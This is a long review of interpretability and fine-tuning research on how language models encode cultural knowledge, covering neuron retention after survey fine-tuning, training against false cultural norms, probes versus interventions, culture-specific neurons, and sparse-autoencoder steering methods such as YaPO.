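In *Aligned but Flattened*, researchers fine-tuned six open models with 4 to 9 billion weights on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries at once. They used 20 respondents per country and 31 questions, each in three wordings, which gave about 24,300 examples. They then compared which neurons were active before and after training. A neuron here is one unit of the feed-forward network inside each layer. It computes a single number from the hidden state $h$, and the numbers for the whole layer are

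$$a=\theta(W_{\text{up}}h),$$

where $W_{\text{up}}$ is a weight matrix and $\theta$ a simple nonlinear function. The measure works like this:

1. Give the model a survey question and record the activation of every neuron.
2. In each layer, keep the 100 neurons with the highest activations.
3. Repeat this for every question and pool the selected neurons into one set, $N_{\text{before}}$.
4. Do the same with the fine-tuned model to get $N_{\text{after}}$.

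The baseline retention ratio is the share of the original set that is still in the new one:

$$\frac{|N_{\text{before}}\cap N_{\text{after}}|}{|N_{\text{before}}|}.$$

Suppose a model has one layer of ten neurons, and we keep the top two for each of three questions. Before training, the pairs are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, so the pooled set has six neurons. After training, the pairs are {7, 8}, {7, 8} and {1, 7}, so the pooled set is {1, 7, 8}, half the size of the old one. Only neuron 1 is in both pooled sets, so the retention ratio is 1/6, or 17%.

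In the real models, the ratio was below 10% in most settings. The new neurons in the set did not make up for the loss. They numbered less than half the original set in most models, and only a quarter of it in Qwen-2.5.

The researchers also measured how much the active neurons for different countries overlapped, and plotted each country as a point in three dimensions. After training, the points were closer together, in a region that hardly overlapped with the old one. By this measure the whole group moved, a kind of shift that a newly fitted probe can miss.

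All 14 countries were in the training data, so this experiment can't show what happens to countries that are left out. A second version of the training excluded the United States and Australia, and the retention ratios were about the same. But the two versions shared 85% of their data, and the ratio pools all the questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether results for the two excluded countries changed less than those for the others.

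### Lost culture or a new task format

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can only change a model within a narrow set of directions, so it displaces less prominent cultural information. They describe this as an interpretation, not a causal test. The measure is weak evidence for it because it counts neurons without regard to what they encode. A neuron that drops from 100th to 101st place counts as lost, even if its activation has barely changed. The same neurons could also activate to different degrees for two countries, and the count would miss the difference.

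A simpler explanation is that every training example asked for a single number, so the models may have developed a routine for choosing numbers that uses the same few neurons each time. An experiment unrelated to culture makes this plausible. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that training models to give ratings substantially changed which words they represented well, while training in a question-and-answer format mostly strengthened the existing pattern.

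A model can retain knowledge even when its performance drops sharply. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. After the researchers briefly retrained it on half of the old data, its accuracy on the other half recovered, so the knowledge had still been there. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) adds that a different prompt can sometimes restore a lost ability without any retraining.

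The same test would work for cultural training. Researchers could briefly retrain the flattened models on some of the cultural questions those models used to answer well, then test them on the rest. They could also ask for something other than a number, such as advice about a Moroccan wedding, and see whether the original neurons became active again. As a control, they could train a copy on numbered questions about the weather. If that copy's retention ratio also fell below 10%, the fall after cultural training would be weak evidence of a change specific to culture.

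### Why the answers became more alike

The models' answers are stronger evidence than the neuron counts. The researchers scored the diversity of the answers a model gave for people from different countries, from 0 if the answers were always the same to 100 if they were always as far apart as possible. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before training and 0.5 to 10.6 afterwards, while their agreement with individual respondents improved by 1.7 to 11.9 points.

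Part of this collapse occurs because the researchers always took the model's most probable option as its answer. If 60% of people in one country and 90% in another choose "yes", a model that had learned both figures would still answer "yes" for everyone, and its diversity score on that question would be zero.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, avoided this problem by using the probabilities themselves. For each question and demographic group, they calculated how often two independent answers would match:

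$$C=\sum_a p(a)^2.$$

If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question, the probability that two randomly drawn answers match, $C$, is 0.52. A model that splits 90 to 10 has a $C$ of 0.82, which is 1.6 times the human value, so its answers are too uniform. Three of the four models tested started with a typical ratio of model to human $C$ between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for all four models on all three surveys, including the World Values Survey. Training on smaller datasets could move a model further from the human level, and one model that started near it became much too uniform before returning to it with more data.

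This shows that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce the variety of opinion within a group, but doesn't directly test whether differences between countries remain. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) compared countries and concluded that training on full answer distributions made models more sensitive to national differences.

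However, the readout can't fully explain the results in *Aligned but Flattened*. A model that had learned the true distributions would always pick the most popular answer. The fine-tuned Gemma gave almost exactly one answer per question, but that answer was the most popular human one only 47.6% of the time. For example, when asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models always said "not very much".

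The researchers think the models defaulted to an option close to most people's answers, but the usual training loss does not reward near misses. It may matter more that the researchers chose training respondents with varied answers, so the most common answer in the training data may not have been the most common one in the population.

The collapse can also occur in the probabilities. After preference training on survey answers, Ziaei let the model choose its answers at random according to their probabilities, and only 3.7% of them changed. The spread of answers stayed at about half the human level overall. It was as low as 11% of the human level for Nigeria, compared with 70–87% for the five Western countries. A smaller model with supervised training lost much less of its spread, so the training method seems to matter.

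### Training on 67 countries and testing on eight others

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment that did leave countries out and also examined the model's activations. The researchers wrote 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an online reference. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented norm is to open it later, and the researchers paired it with a false norm of opening gifts immediately. The model had to advise the host, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the documented norm.

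The researchers trained LoRA adapters on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries and held out eight, including Egypt, Germany, India and Japan. One version of the training used prompts with only the scenario and the country. The other added prompts that also stated a value, a true norm or a false norm, and taught the model to correct false norms.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the documented norm. The three figures in each cell are for the untrained model, the model trained on country prompts, and the model whose training included false norms.

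| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only, training countries | 58.6 / 70.4 / 70.1 | 63.9 / 73.9 / 71.5 | 73.7 / 78.2 / 76.8 |
| Country only, held-out countries | 60.2 / 67.0 / 68.2 | 62.5 / 70.5 / 70.4 | 73.7 / 77.3 / 74.4 |
| True norm, training countries | 93.3 / 99.6 / 86.9 | 93.5 / 99.8 / 88.5 | 95.2 / 100.0 / 90.0 |
| False norm, training countries | 17.3 / 5.7 / 85.4 | 16.8 / 4.0 / 87.6 | 40.8 / 15.3 / 92.4 |
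| False norm, held-out countries | 17.1 / 6.3 / 85.9 | 15.7 / 4.1 / 87.8 | 47.3 / 18.3 / 93.4 |

Training on country prompts raised scores by 11.8, 10.0 and 4.5 points for the training countries and by 6.8, 8.0 and 3.6 points for the held-out countries. Most of the gain for a country therefore did not depend on training on examples from that country.

Llama's results without a country name suggest that it learned instead to rely less on being told the country. When the prompt gave only the scenario, training raised its score from 43.1% to 64.6%, even though the prompt didn't identify which country's norm the answer was supposed to match. Averaged over all the test scenarios, naming the country raised the score by about 16 points before training and only about 4 afterwards.

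Before training, the models' default advice suited English-speaking countries best. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than the rest, and naming the United States changed the hidden state less than naming any other country. Training seems to have given Llama a different default, perhaps more indirect and formal, that suits most of the 75 countries better. Training may have similarly shifted Bielik's answers about God for every persona. Scoring the English-speaking countries separately after training would show whether the answers for those countries got worse.

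### A rule for handling norms

After training on country prompts, the models followed almost every norm in the prompt, true or false, and their resistance to false norms fell to 5.7%, 4.0% and 15.3%. Training that included false norms raised resistance to between 85% and 92%, and it worked just as well for countries held out of training. Arif and colleagues conclude that the models learned how to handle stated norms rather than facts about particular countries.

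The scores support this, but they also suggest that the rule is crude. After training that included the false norms, Llama gave the right advice for 70.1% of the scenarios when the prompt stated no norm and for 85.4% when it stated a false one. A false norm is always the opposite of the true one, so the model can work out the right advice just by recognising that the norm is false.

With no country in the prompt, Llama still resisted 80.4% of the false norms and followed 80.0% of the true ones. Naming the country added only five or six points to each, so Llama must have relied mainly on the norm itself. In this dataset, a norm that matches Anglophone habits, such as opening gifts immediately, is usually false, and the model that wrote the norms may also have worded the true and false ones differently.

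The models also applied the rule when they shouldn't have. Arif and colleagues turned some of the false norms into genuine requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Before this training, Llama advised doing what the person had asked in 74.9% of cases. After training with false norms, it did so in only 25.6%, and Gemma and Qwen showed similar drops. Adding examples of genuine requests to Llama's training raised the figure to 100% and lowered its resistance to false norms by only about three points. Resistance fell more when the prompt named no country, from 80.4% to 66.6%.

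### What changed in the activations

Arif and colleagues looked for a "conflict signal" in the hidden state just before the model starts its answer. They isolated the part of the state that differs between a false norm and a true one only when the prompt names the country. They scored the signal by AUROC, the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen false norm than for a randomly chosen true one, so a signal no better than chance scores 0.5.

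They also measured how much the model relied on the stated norm. They erased the norm by replacing its hidden states after the first layer with the average hidden state of the scenario text, then recorded how much the model's preference between the two possible answers changed. The table lists the models in the same order as before.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict signal (AUROC) | 0.69 / 0.73 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.72 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.98 |
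| Effect of erasing a false norm | 12.7 / 11.8 / 7.1 | 20.0 / 12.8 / 7.2 | 8.6 / 10.6 / 4.7 |
| That effect divided by the effect of erasing a true norm | 1.63 / 1.59 / 1.18 | 1.17 / 1.48 / 0.97 | 1.31 / 1.38 / 0.81 |

Training on country prompts improved the models' advice but hardly changed the conflict signal. Training with false norms made the signal much clearer and reduced the models' reliance on the stated norm. Reliance fell mostly in the early and middle layers, where models that were not fine-tuned take in the norm.

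The size of the erasure effect is hard to compare between versions of a model, because training can change the scale of the model's preferences. Gemma's effect fell from 20.0 to 12.8 after training on country prompts, yet the model became less resistant to false norms. The ratio in the last row avoids this problem. Only training with false norms lowered that ratio in all three models.

A clear signal can still have little effect on the model's answers. Llama's conflict signal, which by construction depends on the country being named, reached 0.95, but naming the country improved Llama's handling of stated norms by only a few points.

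### Knowledge that the model has but does not use

The best evidence that a model can encode cultural knowledge without using it comes from tests in the same study on models without cultural fine-tuning. Arif and colleagues selected the scenarios where a model advised correctly when given only the country. When they added a false norm, Llama gave the right advice in 25.5% of these cases and Gemma in 17.6%. These figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7% when the researchers blocked the rest of the model from accessing the norm's tokens, so the false norm had overridden the models' knowledge without removing it.

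Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, report a larger gap in 18 open models. They listed 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, and the name that fills each role in ten cultures. They tested each model in three ways:

- A linear probe read the hidden states for a sentence like "Jupiter embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and had to identify the culture. It was right 79% of the time on average.
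- In multiple choice, the model had to pick the Roman sky god from the names for all ten cultures. It was right 67% of the time.
- In free generation, the model had to supply the name itself. It was right 26% of the time.

Guessing would score 10% on the first two. For 65% of the names, the probe identified the culture but the model failed to produce the name. The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultures well but fail when they turn that representation into words.

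But the probe predicts the culture from the name, while the free-generation test requires the model to produce the name from the culture. A person may recognise Ukko as Finnish without being able to name the Finnish sky god. Multiple choice doesn't remove this difference, because it also shows the model the name. The models may simply have weak recall. A classifier given only the letters of the names also got 60%, so much of the probe's success may come from spelling.

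Prompting in another language gives better evidence that some of the knowledge was in the model. When a name counted as recovered if the model could produce it in either English or the culture's own language, the share of names recovered was 8 points higher than in the better of the two languages alone. Additional English prompts did not help as much, so asking more often does not fully explain the gain.

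Chelombitko and colleagues describe the failures as a collapse onto dominant traditions. That description fits the multiple-choice questions about Rome, where 49% of the wrong answers were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% expected from random errors. It fits the free answers less well, because the errors there were often refusals or other figures from the right tradition. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers also rarely began with the same word.

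The researchers also copied hidden states from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another. This changed which culture's name the model preferred, most often in the last quarter of the layers. But a hidden state that late in the model may already contain the name the model is about to write, in which case copying it would change the answer even if the model didn't use a separate encoding of culture.

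Training can also change a model's performance without a matching change in what the model encodes. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) compared models before and after training that brought their representations of different languages closer together. On the cultural questions in *BLEnD*, the models' scores fell even though the languages remained largely separable in the middle layers, so probing only those layers would not have revealed the drop.

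### What a probe result needs

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, propose a number for this gap. Let $\hat\pi$ be a probe's accuracy above chance and $\hat\iota$ the effect on a task of intervening on the same information, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Their Representation–Intervention Gap is

$$\text{RIG}=\hat\pi-\hat\iota.$$

If a probe scores 0.8 and the intervention has an effect of 0.1, the gap is 0.7. This means the information is easy to read from the model but has little influence on the task. They expect culturally specific concepts to have large gaps.

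Hsieh and Lian's evidence is preliminary. In nine models, the activations for Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, resembled those for related languages, but training only the neurons tied to a language worked no better than training random ones. They measured similarity instead of fitting a probe, and the similarity closely followed how much text exists in each language. A small effect can also mean that the researchers intervened in the wrong place. Hsieh and Lian accept this and leave open whether other interventions would work. The formula therefore measures the gap for one intervention, and a large value does not prove that the model ignores the information.

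Probe studies often do not include an intervention. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), which probed for nationality in model-written academic text, lists the lack of one as a limitation. Almheiri and colleagues did not intervene on Qwen's encoding of the United Arab Emirates either.

Researchers could test whether that encoding affects Qwen's answers by removing what the probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction for the Emirates, they could replace each hidden state $h$ with

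$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

which removes everything that lies along $w$, then let the model answer as usual. If the sharper encoding produced the better answers, removing it should cost the fine-tuned model more points on Emirati questions than on Syrian ones, and more than it costs the original model. Removing a random direction should do much less harm.

The model might hold the same information in several directions, so the researchers would have to fit new probes and repeat the removal until no probe could identify the Emirates. If Qwen's answers about the Emirates were still as good as before the removal, the improvement must have come from something other than the encoding the probe measured.

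## Neurons and features tied to a single culture

The test suggested for Qwen and the Emirates is an intervention that removes an encoding and checks whether the answers get worse. Researchers have run other interventions on models with no cultural fine-tuning. They switch off chosen parts of a model, or add something to its activations, and see which countries' answers change. A developer might be able to change one country's answers alone if the model stores each country in separate parts, but some spillover is unavoidable if countries share most of their parts.

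### Finding the neurons that matter

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues looked for culture-general neurons, which help with questions about any country, and culture-specific neurons, which mainly help with questions about one country. They searched both the feed-forward networks and the attention modules, which pass information between tokens.

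The direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to set it to zero and see how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.1 million of these neurons, so this would take over a million runs per question. Yamamoto and colleagues estimated the fall from the gradient instead:

$$s=n\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's activation and $P$ the probability of the correct answer. If $n$ is 2 and $P$ rises by 0.05 for each unit of $n$, setting the neuron to zero should lower $P$ by about 0.10. A neuron gets a score at every token, and they kept the highest one. They selected the culture-general neurons like this:

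1. Score every neuron on *BLEnD* multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport.
2. Remove the question, leave the options and instructions, and score the neurons again. Subtract this second score, to discount neurons that only help with the format.
3. Keep the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons.
4. Discard any neuron that ranks in the top 1% on a reading test whose answer is always a country named in the passage, such as where Matthew did his internship.

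For a single country, they used only that country's questions and kept the top 0.3% of neurons. They then dropped any whose score for that country was less than half a standard deviation above the average for all 16 countries and regions.

Without the reading-test filter in step 4, masking the selected neurons (setting them to zero) cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on the reading test from 100% to 0%. With the filter, the score fell only to 96%. A search for "culture neurons" that skips this filter can mostly find neurons that track which country the text mentions.

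### What masking removed

The culture-general neurons made up less than 1% of the neurons searched. The table gives accuracy before and after masking them. In QNLI, one of the general tests, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Model | *BLEnD* | *CulturalBench* | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 78.1 → 62.0 | 79.7 → 75.1 | 75.4 → 72.8 |
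| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 81.3 → 69.8 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 71.3 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 70.5 → 36.9 | 76.7 → 52.0 | 64.4 → 48.6 |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 78.3 → 57.7 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 89.2 → 85.8 |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 71.7 → 56.8 | 79.7 → 71.9 | 74.6 → 70.3 |

Masking the same number of random neurons lowered *BLEnD* scores by at most about two and a half points. The *BLEnD* questions in the table are about education, family and holidays, which were not used to select the neurons, so the selected neurons do more than store facts about food. Masking them also lowered scores on etiquette scenes and short-answer questions in local languages.

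Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that general language understanding remains largely unaffected. This fairly describes the larger Gemma model, but Llama lost 25 points on CommonsenseQA.

The general tests also don't show whether these neurons are specific to culture. Scores hardly changed on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, but MRPC, like QNLI, supplies everything the model needs in the prompt. CommonsenseQA is the only general test that requires the model to recall facts, and all six models lost points on it. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some of its questions are cultural, such as one about which island country ferrets are popular in. But the masked neurons might also help a model recall facts of any kind. Step 2 wouldn't have filtered out such neurons, because without the question the model has no facts to recall. Testing the masked models on chemistry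 or astronomy questions would separate the two explanations.

### Neighbouring countries

Yamamoto and colleagues then masked the culture-specific neurons of eight countries, one country at a time. Each time, they ranked the 16 countries and regions in *BLEnD* from the largest fall in score (rank 1) to the smallest, and they averaged the ranks over the six models.

| Neurons masked | Rank of that country | Next most affected |
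|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0 | Spain (3.7), Azerbaijan (5.7) |
| Indonesia | 1.2 | West Java (2.0), Nigeria (7.0) |
| Iran | 3.5 | Indonesia (4.0), Azerbaijan (4.8) |
| Mexico | 1.2 | Spain (3.8), Indonesia (4.0) |
| South Korea | 1.0 | China (4.3), Indonesia (5.3) |
| Spain | 2.0 | United Kingdom (3.2), Mexico (4.3) |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 | Spain (3.2), United States (5.2) |
| United States | 1.7 | United Kingdom, 5.7; Mexico and Indonesia, 6.3 |

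Masking a country's neurons always hurt performance on questions about that country most, so the neurons are at least partly specific to it. The researchers also conclude that related countries share neurons, since masking Mexico's neurons hurt performance on Spain second most. The evidence for this is uneven. Performance on Indonesia, which has no obvious link to Mexico, fell almost as much as performance on Spain. Indonesia also ranks high in several other rows, which suggests that its questions are easy to disrupt. Masking South Korea's neurons hurt performance on China, but masking China's neurons hurt performance on South Korea less than on most other countries. West Java is a province of Indonesia, so that result is weak evidence about neighbouring countries. On average, performance did fall more for countries in the same region than for countries elsewhere. The difference was clear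 for Spain and the United Kingdom but very small for China and Indonesia.

Results for individual neurons are similar. The highest-scoring neuron for Iran also scored high on questions about Azerbaijan, and it helped on only 38% of the questions about Iran. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that such a neuron encodes particular concepts and does not activate the model's knowledge of Iran in general.

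### Training the parts that hold culture neurons

The masking results suggest that training some parts of a model could damage its cultural knowledge more than training others. To test this, Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on QNLI or MRPC, updating about 10% of its weights each time. One version updated the feed-forward networks of seven early and middle layers, which contain almost half of the culture-general neurons. The other updated parts with no culture-general neurons, mostly attention modules.

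After 600 steps, both versions had improved on the task they were trained for. Scores on the cultural tests fell in the version whose culture-rich parts were trained and hardly changed in the other. Neither version lost cultural knowledge at a third of the original learning rate, but both eventually did at a rate above the original, with the culture-rich version losing it sooner.

This is useful evidence that which part of a model is trained affects what it forgets. It doesn't show that culture neurons are the reason, because the parts trained in the two versions also differed in depth and type of module. Updating the middle feed-forward networks might damage stored facts of any kind. The training data also had nothing to do with culture, so the experiment can't show what happens to a model's knowledge of Spain when a developer trains those layers on data about Mexico.

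### Separating culture from language

A model's neurons for Iranian culture are hard to tell apart from its neurons for Persian. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by subtraction. They first looked for neurons that respond to a language, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. For each neuron they calculated how often it was active in each language, divided these six rates by their sum to get shares $p_k$, and computed the entropy

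$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

A neuron that is equally active in all six languages has the maximum entropy, about 1.79, and one that is active in a single language has an entropy of zero. Namazifard and Galke selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons. They repeated the procedure on MUREL, their collection of 69 cultural datasets covering proverbs, etiquette, survey statements, slang and dialects. They then removed the language neurons from this second set and called the rest "pure" culture neurons.

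On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons in four models were pure, and most were in the upper layers. Masking one culture's neurons made the models worse at predicting text from that culture and had little effect on text from the other five. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons accounted for about 76% of the decline caused by masking all the culture neurons. No pure neuron belonged to all six cultures. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store cultures in separate groups of neurons, which developers could edit one at a time.

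### Why the two studies disagree

Yamamoto and colleagues find the relevant neurons in the early and middle layers and report that some countries share them, whereas Namazifard and Galke find them in the upper layers, with almost no sharing. Differences in method can explain much of the disagreement.

The entropy score makes shared neurons hard to find. A neuron that helps equally with all six cultures has maximum entropy, so the method discards it at the start. This almost guarantees that no neurons common to all six will be found. Yamamoto and colleagues also select for some specificity, but their cutoff is looser and a neuron can count for several countries.

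Language is another likely cause. MUREL's text for each culture is in that culture's own language, and the test measured how well the model predicts such text. Masking neurons that handle Persian slang would worsen predictions of Persian text but not Danish, even if those neurons encode nothing about Iranian customs. Subtracting neurons found with Wikipedia may not remove these slang neurons, since encyclopedia articles contain little slang.

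Yamamoto and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of the pure neurons on Gemma-3-12B. Masking them hardly affected the model's predictions, and masking any of the neuron sets hardly affected its answers to cultural questions in English. Only 60 of the 412 Danish culture neurons remained after subtraction, and two thirds of all the pure neurons were Chinese. The replication was not exact, because Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the model and Namazifard and Galke used the base version.

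The difference in layers may come from how each method treats tokens. The entropy method counts activity over all tokens, though most tokens in a sentence about a wedding, for example, are not about weddings. Yamamoto and colleagues instead use each neuron's highest score. When they switched to the average over tokens, with the same model and questions, the selected neurons were mostly in the very early and very late layers. Masking those neurons lowered the *BLEnD* score by 5 points, compared with 26 for the original set. So at least some of the disagreement about layers comes from the scoring, and the neurons in the middle layers matter more for answers.

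A third experiment suggests that language doesn't fully explain the separateness. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, asked three models questions in English about photographs from 25 cultural groups. In one question, the model has to identify tilgul, an Indian sesame sweet. They scored each neuron by how much more often it was active for its most frequent culture than for the second most frequent, and masked the highest-scoring 1% for each culture. Scores fell much more on questions about that culture than on questions about the others. The neurons clustered in the middle and later layers, in a pattern that varied between models. This method also assigns each neuron to a single culture, so it can't find shared ones, and many groups had only 100 to 200 test questions. But it shows that selecting neurons by their activity can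 find ones that matter for one culture even when the language stays the same.

### Features instead of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Zahraei and colleagues used to study refusals, tries to untangle them. It turns an activation vector $a$ into a much longer list of features $f$, then rebuilds the original from that list:

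$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate copy $\hat a$ and penalises large feature values, so only a few features are active for any text. Ideally each feature stands for a single concept, such as olive oil.

In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) looked for cultural features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a feature as Chinese, for example, if it was more active on questions about China than on questions about 13 other cultures, and more active when the question named China than when it named no country. They also rewrote the questions as sentences with the ending left out. In the final layers, the question and sentence versions shared about a quarter of a culture's top five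 features, compared with less than a tenth for different cultures.

They then removed the features from Gemma one layer at a time. At layer 23, removing the top ten features lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 57% to 31%, while removing ten random ones had little effect. Zou and colleagues conclude that cultural reasoning depends on these features and that cultural information passes through a bottleneck at this depth.

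The features may represent only the name of the country. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions China would pass both of Zou and colleagues' selection tests, and it would remain active when they reworded the question. On questions from *BLEnD*, one of their sources, a model that loses track of the country would have to guess and would score about 25%, not far below the observed 31%. Yamamoto and colleagues use a reading test to guard against this problem, but Zou and colleagues have no equivalent. Random features are also a weak comparison, because most are inactive on any given text. A better comparison would be ten equally active features with no link to culture.

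The removal result is an average over cultures, so it also doesn't tell us whether removing the Chinese features spares questions about Greece.

### Steering a model towards one country

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights. Zou and colleagues built a vector for each of eight cultures from the features they had found, using about 50 labelled examples per culture. Averaged over the eight, steering raised accuracy from 60.3% to 65.0% in Llama and from 53.4% to 61.6% in Gemma. (The paper prints different averages, which don't match its figures for the eight cultures.) Prompts that gave the model a cultural identity reached 64.6% and 59.3%, so steering was about as good as prompting in Llama and slightly better in Gemma.

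Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used steering for creative writing. They collected about 4,300 statements on the cultures of 22 countries and kept the features whose activity said most about which country a statement described. The average activity of these features over a country's statements is the country's prototype, $p_c$. The steering vector is the difference between this prototype and the average prototype of the other countries, translated back into the model's activations:

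$$h'=h+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\,(p_c-\bar p_{\text{others}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting the other countries removes whatever they all have in common.

Many of the features were regional. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared one for olives and olive oil, and 18 of the 22 countries shared one for tea. Others were more specific, such as those for Indian cuisine and institutions or for Japanese government. These descriptions come from automatic labels, so they are only a rough guide.

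Without a country in the prompt, 60% of Gemma-2-9B's responses were closest to the American or British prototype. Two language models then compared steered stories with stories from prompts such as "I am from Thailand". They rated the steered story more faithful to the culture in 48% of cases and the prompted one in 24%, with the rest tied. They rated the steered story better at bringing out less common details in 53% of cases and the prompted one in 17%. Khanuja and colleagues chose the steering strength for each country by looking for the weakest setting that scored higher than the prompt, so the comparison somewhat favours steering.

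The results varied a lot between countries. The vector for Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons and lost three. The vector for Egypt won five and lost 11, but when the prompt also named Egypt, it won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Egyptian vector contains relevant knowledge but does not identify the country clearly enough on its own.

Steering towards Japan also made the responses more similar to the prototypes for South Korea and China, even though the vector was designed to contrast Japan with all the other countries.

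Some of what steering changes may not belong to any country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answers "orange", but says "green" if the question mentions Japan. They made steering vectors from the difference between activations with and without such a cue. A vector made from questions about people's names also worked on questions about cities, and vectors worked across languages. They report preliminary evidence for a universal vector that moves answers towards whichever culture goes with the prompt's language. (The abstract of the 2026 version by Veselovsky and colleagues repeats the first two findings but doesn't mention the universal vector.)

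If that mechanism exists, it would help explain why training on one Arab country improved answers about the others. Training might strengthen the model's general tendency to answer according to the place in question, and American examples could do that as well as Emirati ones. This would be an alternative to the explanation based on answer format, but nobody has checked whether cultural fine-tuning moves activations along such a vector.

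### YaPO

The steering vectors described so far are averages or combinations of existing features. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, learn the vector from preferences instead. Their method, whose name stands for "Yet another Policy Optimization", freezes both the language model and a sparse autoencoder and trains only a list of numbers $v$, one for each feature. At one layer, it changes the activations $h$ to

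$$\Phi_d(h)=\text{Dec}\big(\text{ReLU}(\text{Enc}(h)+d\,v)\big)+\big(h-\text{Dec}(\text{Enc}(h))\big).$$

Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder, and $d$ is 1 for steering towards the preferred behaviour. The last bracket puts back whatever the autoencoder fails to copy, so the model behaves exactly as before when $v$ is zero. Training maximises the average of

$$\log\sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid\Phi_d(h))}{\pi(y_w\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid\Phi_d(h))}{\pi(y_l\mid h)}\right]\right).$$

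This is almost the DPO objective, with the steered model in place of the model being trained and the unsteered model as the reference. In a random half of the training steps, $d$ is −1, so $v$ is trained to make the dispreferred answer $y_l$ more likely when it is subtracted. This trains $v$ to capture the difference between the two answers. BiPO, an earlier method, does the same but learns a vector directly in the model's activations, without the autoencoder.

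Bounhar and colleagues made a vector for each of 15 countries or regions, using questions and answers they generated with Gemini and filtered. Their main model was Gemma-2-2B. The table shows results on a mix of prompts with and without the country's name. Another language model rated the written answers from 0 to 10.

| Language | Multiple choice: unsteered | BiPO | YaPO | Written answers: unsteered | BiPO | YaPO |
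|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8% | 29.2% | 39.3% | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 24.1% | 28.9% | 41.7% | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi (India and Nepal) | 31.0% | 32.3% | 56.8% | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

YaPO greatly improved multiple-choice scores, but its written answers improved much less, and in English they got slightly worse. A simpler method, which steers with the average difference between contrasting examples, raised the Portuguese multiple-choice score to 41.0%, almost as high as YaPO, but cut the rating of the written answers from 5.49 to 2.60. Steering can evidently make a model better at picking options but much worse at writing about the same culture. The unsteered model got only 11.6% of the Moroccan questions right, which is worse than chance if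 they had eight or fewer options. It may often have failed to give a usable answer, in which case some of the gain elsewhere could come from fixing the answer format.

The gains nearly disappeared in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B. On Arabic multiple-choice questions, YaPO raised the model's score from 24.1% to 25.6%, and BiPO raised it to 26.5%. The researchers did not tune YaPO's steering strength for the larger model, so the 25.6% may understate what YaPO can do.

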